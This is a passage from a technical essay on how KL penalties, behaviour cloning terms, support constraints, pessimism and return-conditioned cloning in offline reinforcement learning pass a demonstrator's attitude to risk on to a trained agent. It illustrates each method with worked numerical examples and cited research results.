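The derivation works for other motives because it does not depend on the extra term being a variance. If the demonstrator maximises CVaR, the student at β = τ ranks options by a value halfway between CVaR and the mean. With the same β, if disaster has a 10% chance but the demonstrator believes the chance is 30%, the student acts as if it were 20%. If the demonstrator fears blame worth 26 points, the student acts as if it expected blame worth 13. The KL penalty passes on a mistake about the odds in the same proportion as a considered dislike of risk. Lowering β weakens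 both, so it cannot correct the mistake while preserving the preference.

### Why decisive demonstrators pass on more

The share β/(β + τ) approaches 100% as τ falls, so more consistent demonstrators pass on more of their attitude. For example, three demonstrators might dislike variance equally but differ in consistency, with a student trained to stay close to each at β = 0.5. At τ = 2, the demonstrator takes the good gamble 27% of the time and the student 61%. At τ = 0.5, the figures are 2% and 7.6%, as before. At τ = 0.1, the demonstrator takes it about once in 280 million decisions and the student about once in 70 million. The reward adds 1.4 to the log-odds of gambling in all three cases, but the log-odds start at −0.97, −3.9 and −19.5.

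If a demonstrator follows a strict rule against gambling, an exact clone of them gives gambling a probability of zero. The KL penalty for departing from the clone is then infinite if the agent gives gambling any probability at all. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best policy never incurs this infinite penalty. That policy multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by a finite factor, which depends on the reward and on β, the weight of the penalty. Gambling therefore keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward and however small β is.

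A clone can also be more decisive than the person it imitates. If someone gambles 2% of the time, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 recorded decisions will include no gambles. A clone that copied the recorded frequencies would then never gamble, even though the person is only strongly reluctant to.

The same problem occurs with continuous actions such as steering. Suppose the reference policy draws a steering angle from a bell curve and the agent shifts the curve's centre by one degree. The resulting KL divergence is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is one degree, but 50 nats if it is a tenth of a degree. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the divergence grows without limit as the curve narrows and can become too large for the computer to handle. Setting a minimum width for the curve was not enough to make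 learning effective.

In language models, a strong preference for one answer may come largely from the answer's length. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* describes a test in which a model generated two answers to each prompt. The reference policy usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The paper suggests that length may be the cause. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to fall exponentially as the answer gets longer. If a refusal is much shorter than a full answer, the reference policy may give the refusal a much higher probability partly for this reason.

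### Several decisions in a row

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of each action includes what happens later. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy at each step is still the reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor, but the exponent now contains all later rewards minus all later penalties. Those penalties depend on the reference policy, so the reward term no longer cancels when we compare two students.

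Suppose a driver first chooses between two roads. The main road always yields 1.3, and the side road leads to the choice between the safe action and the good gamble. Both demonstrators take each road half the time and differ only in how often they gamble afterwards. At β = 0.5, the side road is worth 1.03 to the cautious student and 1.66 to the reckless one, after penalties, so the cautious student takes it 37% of the time and the reckless student 67%. A demonstrator's attitude to a danger can therefore change the agent's decisions before the danger arises.

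The single-decision result still holds for a chatbot that writes one answer and receives one reward at the end. The only randomness between tokens comes from the chatbot's own choices, so we can treat the whole answer as one action.

### Imperfect training and mixed demonstrators

The formula for P* describes perfect training of a model that can represent any policy. Real training falls short of this, and an agent with policy P scores β · KL(P ‖ P*) less than the best possible. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same identity. The gap can be very small. If the cautious student learned nothing and still took the good gamble 2% of the time, it would score 1.014, against a best possible score of 1.030. Training that stops slightly early can therefore leave nearly all of the demonstrator's caution in place.

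Even without the penalty, a model typically stays close to the base policy, because training starts there and rarely continues until the model stops changing (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*).

Training can also exaggerate the starting policy's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to print either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In theory, the ratio between the two should have stayed the same. However, in all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up printing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. If the same thing happened with a cautious and a reckless way of earning the same reward, an agent that started with a mild preference for one could end up using only that one.

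In some methods, even perfect training would exaggerate the starting policy's preferences. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct answer in its prompt. They prove that the best policy under this method can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct answers. In a small test with two equally rewarded groups of actions, the method settled on the group that the starting policy slightly favoured, at every penalty strength they tried. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both groups.

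Many training programs for language models generate a group of answers to the same prompt and divide the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. This rescaling also changes how much of the demonstrator's attitude to risk the agent inherits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that, with a KL penalty, such training has a single resting point between the extremes. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the reward's influence where payoffs vary widely, and those situations are often the dangerous ones. For the reckless student facing the bad gamble, the standard deviation is about 6.5, so the 0.3-point disadvantage of gambling shrinks to 0.05. At β = 0.5, the student would gamble 89% of the time, compared with 83% without the rescaling.

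Records from several people make the result harder to predict, because a mixture of softmax choosers is not usually a softmax chooser. A clone trained on equal numbers of records from the cautious and the reckless demonstrator gambles 46% of the time, which is close to even although each demonstrator has a clear preference. At β = 0.5, its student takes the good gamble 78% of the time and the bad one 32%. Separate students, one for each demonstrator, would average 52% and 42%, so the pooled student does better on both gambles. Disagreement between demonstrators, like inconsistency in one person, gives the reward more influence.

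### The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

Another way to justify the KL penalty makes no appeal to the demonstrator's good judgement. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that a single decision under the penalty is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary who can reduce the agent's payoffs. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse the game for sequences of decisions and work out which changes the adversary can make. For a single decision, the adversary subtracts an amount c(a) from the reward of each action, subject to

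Σ Q(a) · exp( c(a)/β ) ≤ 1

A negative c(a) raises the reward. Under this limit, the adversary can't cut the reward of one action that the reference policy takes without raising the reward of another. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward after any permitted change is at least as high as its score on the original objective, including the KL penalty.

The adversary's most damaging choice is c(a) = β · ln( P(a)/Q(a) ), which cuts the reward of every action the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. When the cautious student faces the good gamble at β = 0.5, the adversary cuts the gamble's reward from 1.7 to 1.03 and raises the safe action's reward from 1 to 1.03. Both actions then have the same reward, so the student has no reason to change its policy.

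This interpretation gives engineers a reason to use the penalty when they distrust the reward. A larger β protects against larger errors but lowers the guaranteed score. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) reports a test in which agents learned to control a simulated running robot using a deliberately altered reward. A bonus for varied behaviour, which is equivalent to a penalty with a uniform reference policy, improved their performance on the true reward, but too large a bonus made it worse. The test supports the idea that the penalty protects against reward errors, but it does not show what happens when the reference policy is reckless.

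The adversarial account is consistent with the inheritance result, because both describe the same best policy. The adversary changes average rewards but not the spread of outcomes, so the game does not make the agent more averse to risk. The limit on the adversary's changes depends on the reference policy, so the demonstrator's habits determine which reward errors the agent guards against. When the reckless student faces the bad gamble, the adversary's most damaging choice is to cut the safe action's reward from 1 to 0.74 and raise the gamble's from 0.70 to 0.74, so the student is protected against an overestimate of the safe action's reward.

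The reckless student has almost no protection against the more worrying possibility that the gamble is worse than the reward indicates. Its guaranteed average on the bad gamble is at least 0.7395. If a disaster actually deducts 20.2 points instead of 20, and nothing else changes, the student's average falls to 0.734.

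## Cloning terms, support limits and pessimism in offline learning

The usual KL penalty preserves some of every tendency in the demonstrator's behaviour. Offline learning often relies on other constraints. Engineers may add a behaviour cloning term to the reward, forbid actions absent from the data, or lower the estimated value of anything the data covers poorly. All of these guard against overestimating untried actions, but each passes on a different part of the demonstrator's behaviour.

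### Reversing the penalty

Because behaviour cloning minimises KL(demonstrator ‖ agent), adding a cloning term to the reward objective amounts to a KL penalty with the two policies swapped. With P for the agent, Q for the reference policy and r for the average reward, as before, the objective is

Σ P(a) · r(a) − β · KL(Q ‖ P)

Papers name the two orders differently. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) calls this one reversed, while *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls it forward.

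Moving a little probability onto action a changes the objective at the rate r(a) + β · Q(a)/P(a). At the optimum, this rate must be the same number c for every action the reference policy takes, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for P(a) gives

P(a) = β · Q(a) / (c − r(a))

where c takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the cautious student facing the good gamble at β = 0.5, c is 1.7304. The probability of gambling is then 0.5 · 0.02/0.0304, or about 33%, against 7.6% under the usual order.

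The difference arises because the reversed divergence averages over the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator rarely gambles, so the agent's extra gambling raises the divergence mainly by making safe choices less likely. If the agent gambles 33% of the time instead of 2%, the divergence is 0.32 nats in the reversed order and 0.67 in the usual one.

The reversed penalty stops the agent from dropping any of the demonstrator's habits entirely, because it becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to anything the reference policy does. At β = 0.5, the reckless student takes the bad gamble 81% of the time under the reversed penalty and 83% under the usual one. At β = 0.18, the reversed penalty does better (48% against 63%), but it does worse when β is smaller. The student still takes the gamble 15% of the time against 2.2% at β = 0.05, and 3% against less than once in a trillion decisions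 at β = 0.01. As β falls, the probability of a dangerous habit shrinks only in proportion to β under the reversed penalty, but exponentially under the usual one.

The reversed penalty also does not confine the agent to recorded actions. If the demonstrator never gambles, the usual penalty keeps the agent from ever gambling, but under the reversed penalty at β = 0.5 the agent takes the good gamble 29% of the time. That is an improvement if the gamble does average 1.7, but in offline learning the 1.7 would be an extrapolation, because nobody has tried the action.

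*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* shows that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, approximately follows the same reversed-penalty optimum when it searches over possible moves, with a neural network's first guess as the reference policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the scores such a search uses to rank moves are equal at the optimum, and they correspond to the common value c. In AlphaZero, β shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the first guess loses influence as evidence builds up. Most offline training uses penalties with a fixed weight, so more evidence does not loosen them.

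### A squared cloning term

When actions are continuous, as with speed or steering, the cloning term is often just a squared distance. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an existing algorithm for agents that can experiment, and changed one line so that the agent maximises

λ · (estimated value of its action) − (its action − recorded action)²

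TD3+BC also rescales the inputs. It matched the best offline methods then available in less than half the computing time, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a strong baseline. TD3 has its own safeguard, which is to train two value estimates and use the smaller.

Suppose that a driver's records show 20 mph on a street where 30 mph has the highest value, and that the value falls with the square of the distance from 30. If w is λ times the steepness of that fall, the agent's best speed is

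(w · 30 + 20) / (w + 1)

With w = 1 the agent settles at 25 mph, halfway between the demonstrated speed and the best one. With w = 4 it settles at 28 mph. If the demonstrator is a reckless driver who does 45 mph, the agent settles at 37.5 mph with w = 1. The agent keeps 1/(w + 1) of the gap between the demonstrated speed and the best one, whether the demonstrator was too slow or too fast.

This share does not depend on how consistent the demonstrator was. The average squared distance from the agent's speed to the recorded speeds equals the squared distance to their mean plus their variance, which the agent cannot change. A driver who always does 20 mph therefore influences the agent as much as one who averages 20 but ranges from 10 to 30, whereas under the usual KL penalty the consistent driver would have more influence. The drawback is that only the mean matters. If half the recorded drivers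 pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the cloning term draws the agent straight towards it, and only the value estimate can steer it away.

Fujimoto and Gu remark that no fundamental argument favours one distance measure over another for reducing errors on untried actions. But the choice matters a good deal for how risk attitudes transfer, as these examples show.

Staying close to the data did not make the agents reliable. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained agent for ten episodes and compared its worst result with its average. Agents that had learned by experimenting performed consistently, but agents trained with every offline method varied surprisingly widely between episodes. TD3+BC always chooses the same action in the same situation, so randomness in the policy was not the cause. They hypothesize that small deviations lead the agent into situations the data does not cover.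 An agent can therefore learn a demonstrator's average speed but not the steadiness that made that speed safe.

### Limiting the agent to recorded actions

The KL penalty and the squared term both hold the agent near what the demonstrator usually did. Mao and colleagues call these density constraints, and they prove that such a constraint ties the agent's return to the demonstrator's. If the KL divergence in either order is at most D, and rewards lie between 0 and R, then

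agent's return ≤ demonstrator's return + 2R · √(D/2) / (1 − γ)²

The bound is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and the formula narrows the possible returns only when D is below 0.00005 nats. It still captures the general problem that a few excellent decisions in the records help little if most of the records are poor.

A support constraint is more permissive. The agent may take any action that the demonstrator took, however rarely, but no others. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) describes an early version, BEAR, which limits the statistical distance between a batch of the agent's actions and a batch from a model of the demonstrator.

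A later method, InAC, explicitly removes the demonstrator's frequencies. As *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) explains, InAC trains the agent to imitate recorded actions, weighting each one by an exponential function of its value divided by the demonstrator's probability of taking it. The division multiplies the weight of an action that makes up 2% of the records by 50, and that of an action that makes up 90% by 1.11. This cancels the frequencies, so the agent's probabilities become proportional to exp(r(a)/β) over the recorded actions. Both demonstrators in the running example sometimes gamble and sometimes play safe, so their students learn identical policies.

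The table shows how often each student gambles at β = 0.5. The last row shows how often each student gambles if it takes the recorded action with the highest average reward.

| Constraint | Good gamble, cautious student | Good gamble, reckless student | Bad gamble, cautious student | Bad gamble, reckless student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 7.6% | 97% | 1.1% | 83% |
| Reversed KL penalty | 33% | 96% | 1.3% | 81% |
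| Support constraint, InAC weights | 80% | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Support constraint, best action only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With InAC weights, the cautious demonstrator's student takes the bad gamble about thirty times as often as it would under the usual penalty, so it loses a caution that was correct in this case. Taking only the best recorded action avoids that, but the agent then depends entirely on its value estimates. A thousand decisions by the cautious demonstrator contain about 20 gambles, and there is a 12% chance that none of them ended in disaster. An agent trained on records without a disaster would estimate that the gamble always yields 3 and would always take it, even if it were the bad one.

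Under a support constraint, an agent cannot choose an action that is missing from the records. If every recorded driver overtook, the agent must overtake too, whatever the reward for waiting. Frequency also still matters in deciding which actions count as missing. Mao and colleagues define the support as the actions whose probability exceeds some threshold. If a cautious demonstrator gambles between 1% and 5% of the time, an agent trained on its records can gamble freely under a 1% threshold but cannot gamble at all under a 5% threshold.

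The benchmark scores partly support this account. Mao and colleagues compared ten methods on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, where 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. TD3+BC and the support-constrained method SPOT averaged 104.9 and 105.2 on three sets of expert records, and 7.0 and 17.1 on three sets of records from random behaviour. The choice of constraint therefore made little difference unless the demonstrator was poor, and even SPOT learned little from random records. However, BEAR, which also uses a support constraint, did much worse than TD3+BC across the 15 locomotion datasets, with a total of 582 against 1,013. A support constraint depends on an accurate model of what the demonstrator might have done, and Mao and colleagues regard that model as the weak point of the approach.

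Mao and colleagues' own method does not model the demonstrator. It lets the agent choose any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and that distance is small for actions that turned out well and larger for actions that turned out badly. It scored 1,195 on the same 15 datasets. When Mao and colleagues mixed expert records with random ones, its lead over the other kinds of constraint grew as the share of expert records fell. When they discarded part of the data from a maze task, it also led for nearly every amount discarded. These scores measure reward, not safety. The method allows the most freedom around the worst recorded actions, where the value estimates alone determine whether the agent moves away from danger or further into it.

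Researchers in 2026 still treat the trade-off as open. *LASER* (2026) warns that a penalty may fail to keep out unseen actions or hold back improvement on the demonstrator, depending on the distance used. According to *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that start from a hard limit on distance replace it in practice with a weighted penalty. The penalty lets the agent exceed the intended limit when the estimated value is high enough, which is when an overestimate is most likely.

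### False certainty away from the data

The calculations so far assume that the reference policy accurately copies the demonstrator. But a cloned policy also outputs probabilities in situations the demonstrator never met, where it has no examples to copy. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that these probabilities can be both arbitrary and extremely confident.

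These clones are neural networks that output a bell curve over actions, with a mean and a standard deviation for each situation. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions, which fixes both numbers where there are records, but nothing in it encourages a wide curve elsewhere. The curve should widen in unfamiliar situations, because the records don't show what the demonstrator would do there. In a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, the curve in unfamiliar situations narrowed almost to nothing, and it kept narrowing as training continued.

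As in the earlier steering example, the KL penalty for a given departure rises steeply as the curve narrows. Suppose engineers clone a driver from records made in dry weather, and the clone happens to output 30 mph on an icy road. If the curve's standard deviation is only 2 mph, slowing to 20 incurs a penalty of 12.5 nats, so the agent stays near 30 unless the reward for slowing down is very large. The driver may always have slowed down on ice, in which case the penalty makes the agent more reckless than the driver ever was. In other cases, it could make the agent too cautious.

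Narrow curves also disrupt training. The clone's contribution to each adjustment of the agent grows as one over the variance, so a curve a tenth as wide makes that contribution a hundred times larger. To separate this effect from the quality of the clone's actions, the researchers fixed a reference policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only its variance, testing 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalties and adjustments exploded, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed.

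Rewarding the clone for wider curves only partly fixed the narrowing and left patches of high variance in odd places. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent it either. A Gaussian process did work. This statistical model predicts an action for a new situation from its similarity to the recorded ones. Its curve is narrow near the recorded situations and returns to a wide default far from all of them, so the penalty fades where the demonstrator gave no example.

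In one comparison, the reference policies differed only in their variances, which came from different models. Their shared mean actions opened the door about 80% of the time. Agents trained with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variances succeeded nearly every time. On a simulated running robot, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen. The increase in training time was moderate, from 12 to 47 seconds per round with 15,000 recorded steps.

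After studying the demonstrations, all of these agents could experiment in a simulator, where the freedom to explore unfamiliar situations is an advantage. That freedom is less clearly an advantage in a hospital or on a public road. A well-calibrated clone no longer pushes the agent toward habits the demonstrator never showed, but it also restrains the agent least where the records contain the least information about consequences.

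### Pessimism and the number of records

Pessimistic methods, by contrast, assume that unfamiliar actions are bad. A simple version subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the records. In the running example, let the penalty be 5/√n and suppose that the estimated averages are correct before it is subtracted.

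In 1,000 decisions, the cautious demonstrator gambles about 20 times. After the deduction for pessimism, the good gamble is worth 0.58 and the safe action 0.84, so the agent plays safe. In 10,000 decisions, the demonstrator gambles about 200 times. The values become 1.35 and 0.95, so the agent gambles every time. A KL penalty with a fixed β would pass on the same share of the demonstrator's caution for both dataset sizes, but under pessimism the caution disappears once there is enough data.

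Pessimism can also make an agent reckless. A thousand decisions by the reckless demonstrator contain about 900 gambles and 100 safe choices. If the gamble is the bad one, the agent still takes it, because the safe action has fewer records and so receives a larger deduction, which leaves it worth 0.50 against 0.53 for the gamble. With ten thousand decisions, the agent would play safe, because the safe action would be worth 0.84 and the gamble 0.65. Pessimism about missing records therefore differs from a risk-averse value estimate, which marks an action down for well-documented bad outcomes.

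The deduction never shrinks for actions and situations missing from the dataset, however large the dataset is. With enough data, a pessimistic agent therefore inherits the limits of the recorded data, and how often each action or situation appears within those limits matters less and less.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

These limits can matter so much that the reward has little effect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, giving many of the agents deliberately wrong rewards. These were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The algorithms ranged from ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, to a return-conditioned policy, which imitates runs that reached a chosen return.

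A small grid world shows how an agent can learn from such data. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recorded runs were clumsy. A run ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent solved the task when trained with each of three wrong rewards, while a clone of the recorded behaviour failed.

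Suppose every recorded reward is zero, a complete run lasts 20 steps, and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to each missing step. A run that ends in lava after 5 steps has a value of −15, and a complete run has a value of 0. The agent avoids the lava because the records stop there, even though it has no information that lava is harmful.

Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves approximately as if it were maximising the given reward while never leaving the recorded situations and actions. Cloning lacks this property, because an action that is common in the records can still lead, some steps later, to a situation where the records end. The proof assumes that the records cover everything the best policy would do. Whether the pessimistic algorithm behaves well depends on the data. If every way of staying within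 the records is good, it will behave well with any reward.

The table gives ATAC's scores on four D4RL datasets, on the same scale as before.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Clone | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, mixed behaviour | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
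| Halfcheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot, and its episodes end when it falls. In the medium-skill records, the runs that lasted longest also scored best. Agents trained on wrong rewards did better than the recorded behaviour, the clone and even the agent trained on the true reward. When trained on the negated reward, the robot stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recorded runs.

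The mixed hopper records come from many different policies, so the agent can stay within them in many ways. With the negated reward, it still stayed up for 910 steps on average but scored only 48. It had inherited the habit of not falling, but on this dataset it needed the true reward to learn to move forward. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can do harm when the reward is unreliable. Varied data give the agent more good options, but they also remove the restriction that kept it from behaving badly.

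The halfcheetah, a running robot, has no such restriction. Each of its episodes lasts exactly 1,000 steps, good or bad, so the length of a record doesn't indicate how good the run was. On the mixture of medium and expert runs, the agents with wrong rewards did worse than the clone. They did well on purely expert records, because staying within that data requires behaving like an expert.

The effect also appeared in tasks with a goal. Li and colleagues recorded 10 clean and 100 noisy demonstrations of a robot arm on each of 15 tasks. In a peg-insertion task, the clone succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 88% of the time with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward.

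Some of these results depended on information that someone with a wrong reward would not normally have. For the wrong-reward tests on the hopper, Li and colleagues deleted the last step of every fall, which requires knowing which steps are failures. Otherwise the agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by testing trial agents in the simulator and keeping the setting with the best true score, which a hospital with only records could not do. The effect also varied with the algorithm. CQL, a popular method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, scored 81 on medium-skill records of a walking robot with the true reward and 2 with zero reward.

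### Deleting the unsafe steps

If an agent stays within the records it learned from, engineers might be able to set its safety level by editing them. Li and colleagues prove that when the records cover only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, visit only safe situations. The people who supplied the data need not have acted safely, because engineers can remove the unsafe steps afterwards.

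They tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a point-shaped or car-shaped robot pushes objects, presses buttons, reaches goals or drives in circles, and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe. They deleted every step with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with no other safety mechanism. An agent counted as safe if its total cost stayed within a limit of about 34.

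ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. For comparison, Li and colleagues took the best specialised safe algorithm for each task, trained on the full data with costs included, and these were safe on 7. Simply deleting the unsafe steps thus did about as well as using purpose-built methods, but neither approach was dependable. On the four circle tasks, the agents trained on filtered data incurred 2.4 to 6 times the cost limit, and the specialised algorithms incurred 0.7 to 2.5 times. ATAC also exceeded the limit on one goal task and on both of the car's button tasks.

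Li and colleagues suspect that the circle data are hard to learn safety from, since other methods struggle there too. The deletion may also contribute, because it removes the step on which the robot crosses the line but keeps the approach to it. The agent then depends on a neural network to assign a low value to a gap surrounded by high-value records. Networks tend to fill such gaps by extrapolation, which is the original difficulty of offline learning.

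### When the limits of the records are bad

In the successful cases, the people who gathered the data had reasons to stop when things went wrong. A run ends when the robot falls, and a supervisor takes the wheel before a crash. Stopping early keeps the dangerous situations out of the data, so an agent trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar situations learns to avoid them.

Some ways of keeping records have the opposite effect. Suppose a hospital closes a patient's file on recovery but follows patients with complications for weeks. The treatments that went badly then have the long records, and an agent that assumes the worst wherever a record ends would favour them, even if the doctors who supplied the data were careful and mostly chose well. A designer can fix this fault by marking recovery as a lasting good state. Li and colleagues did the same for the robot arm, where the recording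 of a successful attempt ended at the goal. They note that without the marker, successes and failures would all have had the same length, and the records would not generally have favoured success.

The problem is harder to fix when the safe option is missing from the data. If a delivery company records only its fastest routes, a pessimistic agent will avoid driving slowly because it avoids anything outside the data. Changing the reward does not help much, because the algorithm's pessimism about unrecorded behaviour outweighs whatever the new reward assigns to it. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with the user's intention, offline learning can go wrong even with the right reward. They raise the same concern about racial and gender bias in records, which relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct. They recommend that people who publish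 datasets describe how they collected and cleaned them.

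## Imitating only the successes: how luck is mistaken for skill

Some methods train the agent to copy only the actions that led to the demonstrator's best results, without a penalty or value estimates. This takes only supervised training, which is easier to run than reinforcement learning. However, when outcomes depend partly on chance, some of the best results are lucky, and an agent that copies the actions behind them can be far more reckless than the demonstrator.

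### Selecting by outcome

In filtered cloning, engineers discard the runs that failed or scored below a threshold, and clone the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents. A return-conditioned policy learns from every run but receives the run's return as an extra input. To use it, engineers enter a high return, and the policy predicts what the demonstrator did in runs that ended with that return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a neural network that also takes the run's history as input.

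Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out the policy that such training produces with unlimited data:

P(a) = Q(a) · Pr(g | a) / Pr(g)

Here Q is the demonstrator's policy, g is the requested return, Pr(g | a) is how often action a led to that return, and Pr(g) is how often the return occurred overall.

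Suppose engineers train such a policy on the cautious demonstrator's records and request a return of 3. Only a gamble can pay 3, so the probability of gambling is

0.02 · 0.9 / (0.02 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0) = 1

The agent always gambles, although the demonstrator gambled only 2% of the time. This is true for both the good gamble and the bad one, and would be true even if a disaster lost the agent a million points, because the calculation excludes the losing gambles.

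Keeping only the best records has a similar effect. Winning gambles make up 1.8% of the cautious demonstrator's decisions, so the best 1% of the records are all winning gambles. The best 10% consist of all the winning gambles plus some safe choices, so an agent trained to imitate them gambles 18% of the time.

Requesting a lower return does not solve the problem. A target of 3 gives the right behaviour for the good gamble and the wrong behaviour for the bad one, and a target of 1 does the reverse. To choose the right target, engineers have to know the gamble's average payoff, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They can't request the good gamble's average of 1.7 either, because no single decision returned 1.7.

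Choosing the highest-scoring demonstrators instead of the highest-scoring decisions also favours lucky gamblers. Suppose 1,000 people make ten decisions each, and half always take the bad gamble while half always play safe. The safe players finish with 10 points. The gamblers average 7, but about 35% never lose and finish with 30, so the top 100 people are all gamblers. Longer records correct this only slowly. After 100 decisions, 32% of the gamblers are still ahead of every safe player, and after 1,000 about 8% are.

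### Weighting by a single sampled return

A gentler method keeps all the records but weights each one by exp(return/β) during cloning. This resembles the standard solution for KL-penalised training, except that the exponent contains the outcome of a single decision instead of an action's average reward.

For the bad gamble at β = 0.5, a win has a weight of exp(6), or 403, a disaster has a weight of practically zero, and the safe action has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39. The cautious demonstrator's student therefore gambles with probability

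0.02 · 0.9 · 403 / (0.02 · 0.9 · 403 + 0.98 · 7.39) = 50%

With the average reward in the exponent, the figure was 1.1%. The reckless demonstrator's student gambles 99.8% of the time, against 83%.

With sampled returns, lowering β makes the problem worse because the largest payoff dominates everything else. At β = 0.1, even the cautious demonstrator's student gambles almost every time. Under the ordinary KL penalty, by contrast, a small β made both students give up the bad gamble.

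### Conditioning on success also changes the odds

The error is closely related to the Bayesian account of KL-penalised training. In that account, the reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, the belief after taking the evidence into account. Korbak and colleagues point out that training is only one way to approximate a posterior. Another is to sample from the original model and discard unacceptable answers, as in filtered cloning.

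This account works for the language models because each complete text has a fixed reward. When the same action can lead to different rewards, conditioning on success changes beliefs about the outcome as well as the action. In the example, the gamble's true chance of disaster is one in ten, but the posterior puts it below one in 10^20. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that exact inference amounts to letting the agent influence the world's randomness with a penalty, so the inferred outcomes of risky actions leave out the unlikely but extremely bad ones. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the next state as if it would "conspire" to produce good results.

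Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, separate the two changes by giving each its own penalty. Their formulation uses costs, but in terms of rewards it is

maximise: expected reward − β_policy · KL(agent ‖ reference) − β_world · KL(imagined odds ‖ true odds)

The agent chooses both its policy and the imagined odds, and the expected reward is the average under those odds. The best solution values an action at

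β_world · ln( average of exp(reward/β_world) )

where the average uses the true odds. With β_world = 0.5, the bad gamble has a value of 2.95. We can check this directly. Raising the chance of winning from 90% to practically 100% has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, so the imagined luck costs 0.053 points and secures a payoff of 3.

When the two penalties have the same strength, the solution is exactly the policy obtained by conditioning on success. When the imagined odds must equal the true ones, the solution is the ordinary KL-penalised policy. The formulation also covers a pessimistic version, in which an opponent changes the odds and is penalised for doing so. The table shows how the cautious demonstrator's student treats the bad gamble in each case, with β_policy = 0.5.

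| How the agent treats chance | Value of the bad gamble | How often the student gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its luck, β_world = 0.5 | 2.95 | 50% |
| Chooses its luck, β_world = 10 | 2.06 | 14% |
| Accepts the true odds | 0.70 | 1.1% |
| Opponent chooses the odds, β_world = 10 | −3.40 | 3 times in a million |

The student's policy is tied equally tightly to the demonstrator's in all four rows. A cautious demonstrator therefore offers little protection if the training method itself makes the student risk-seeking.

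### Experiments with lucky outcomes

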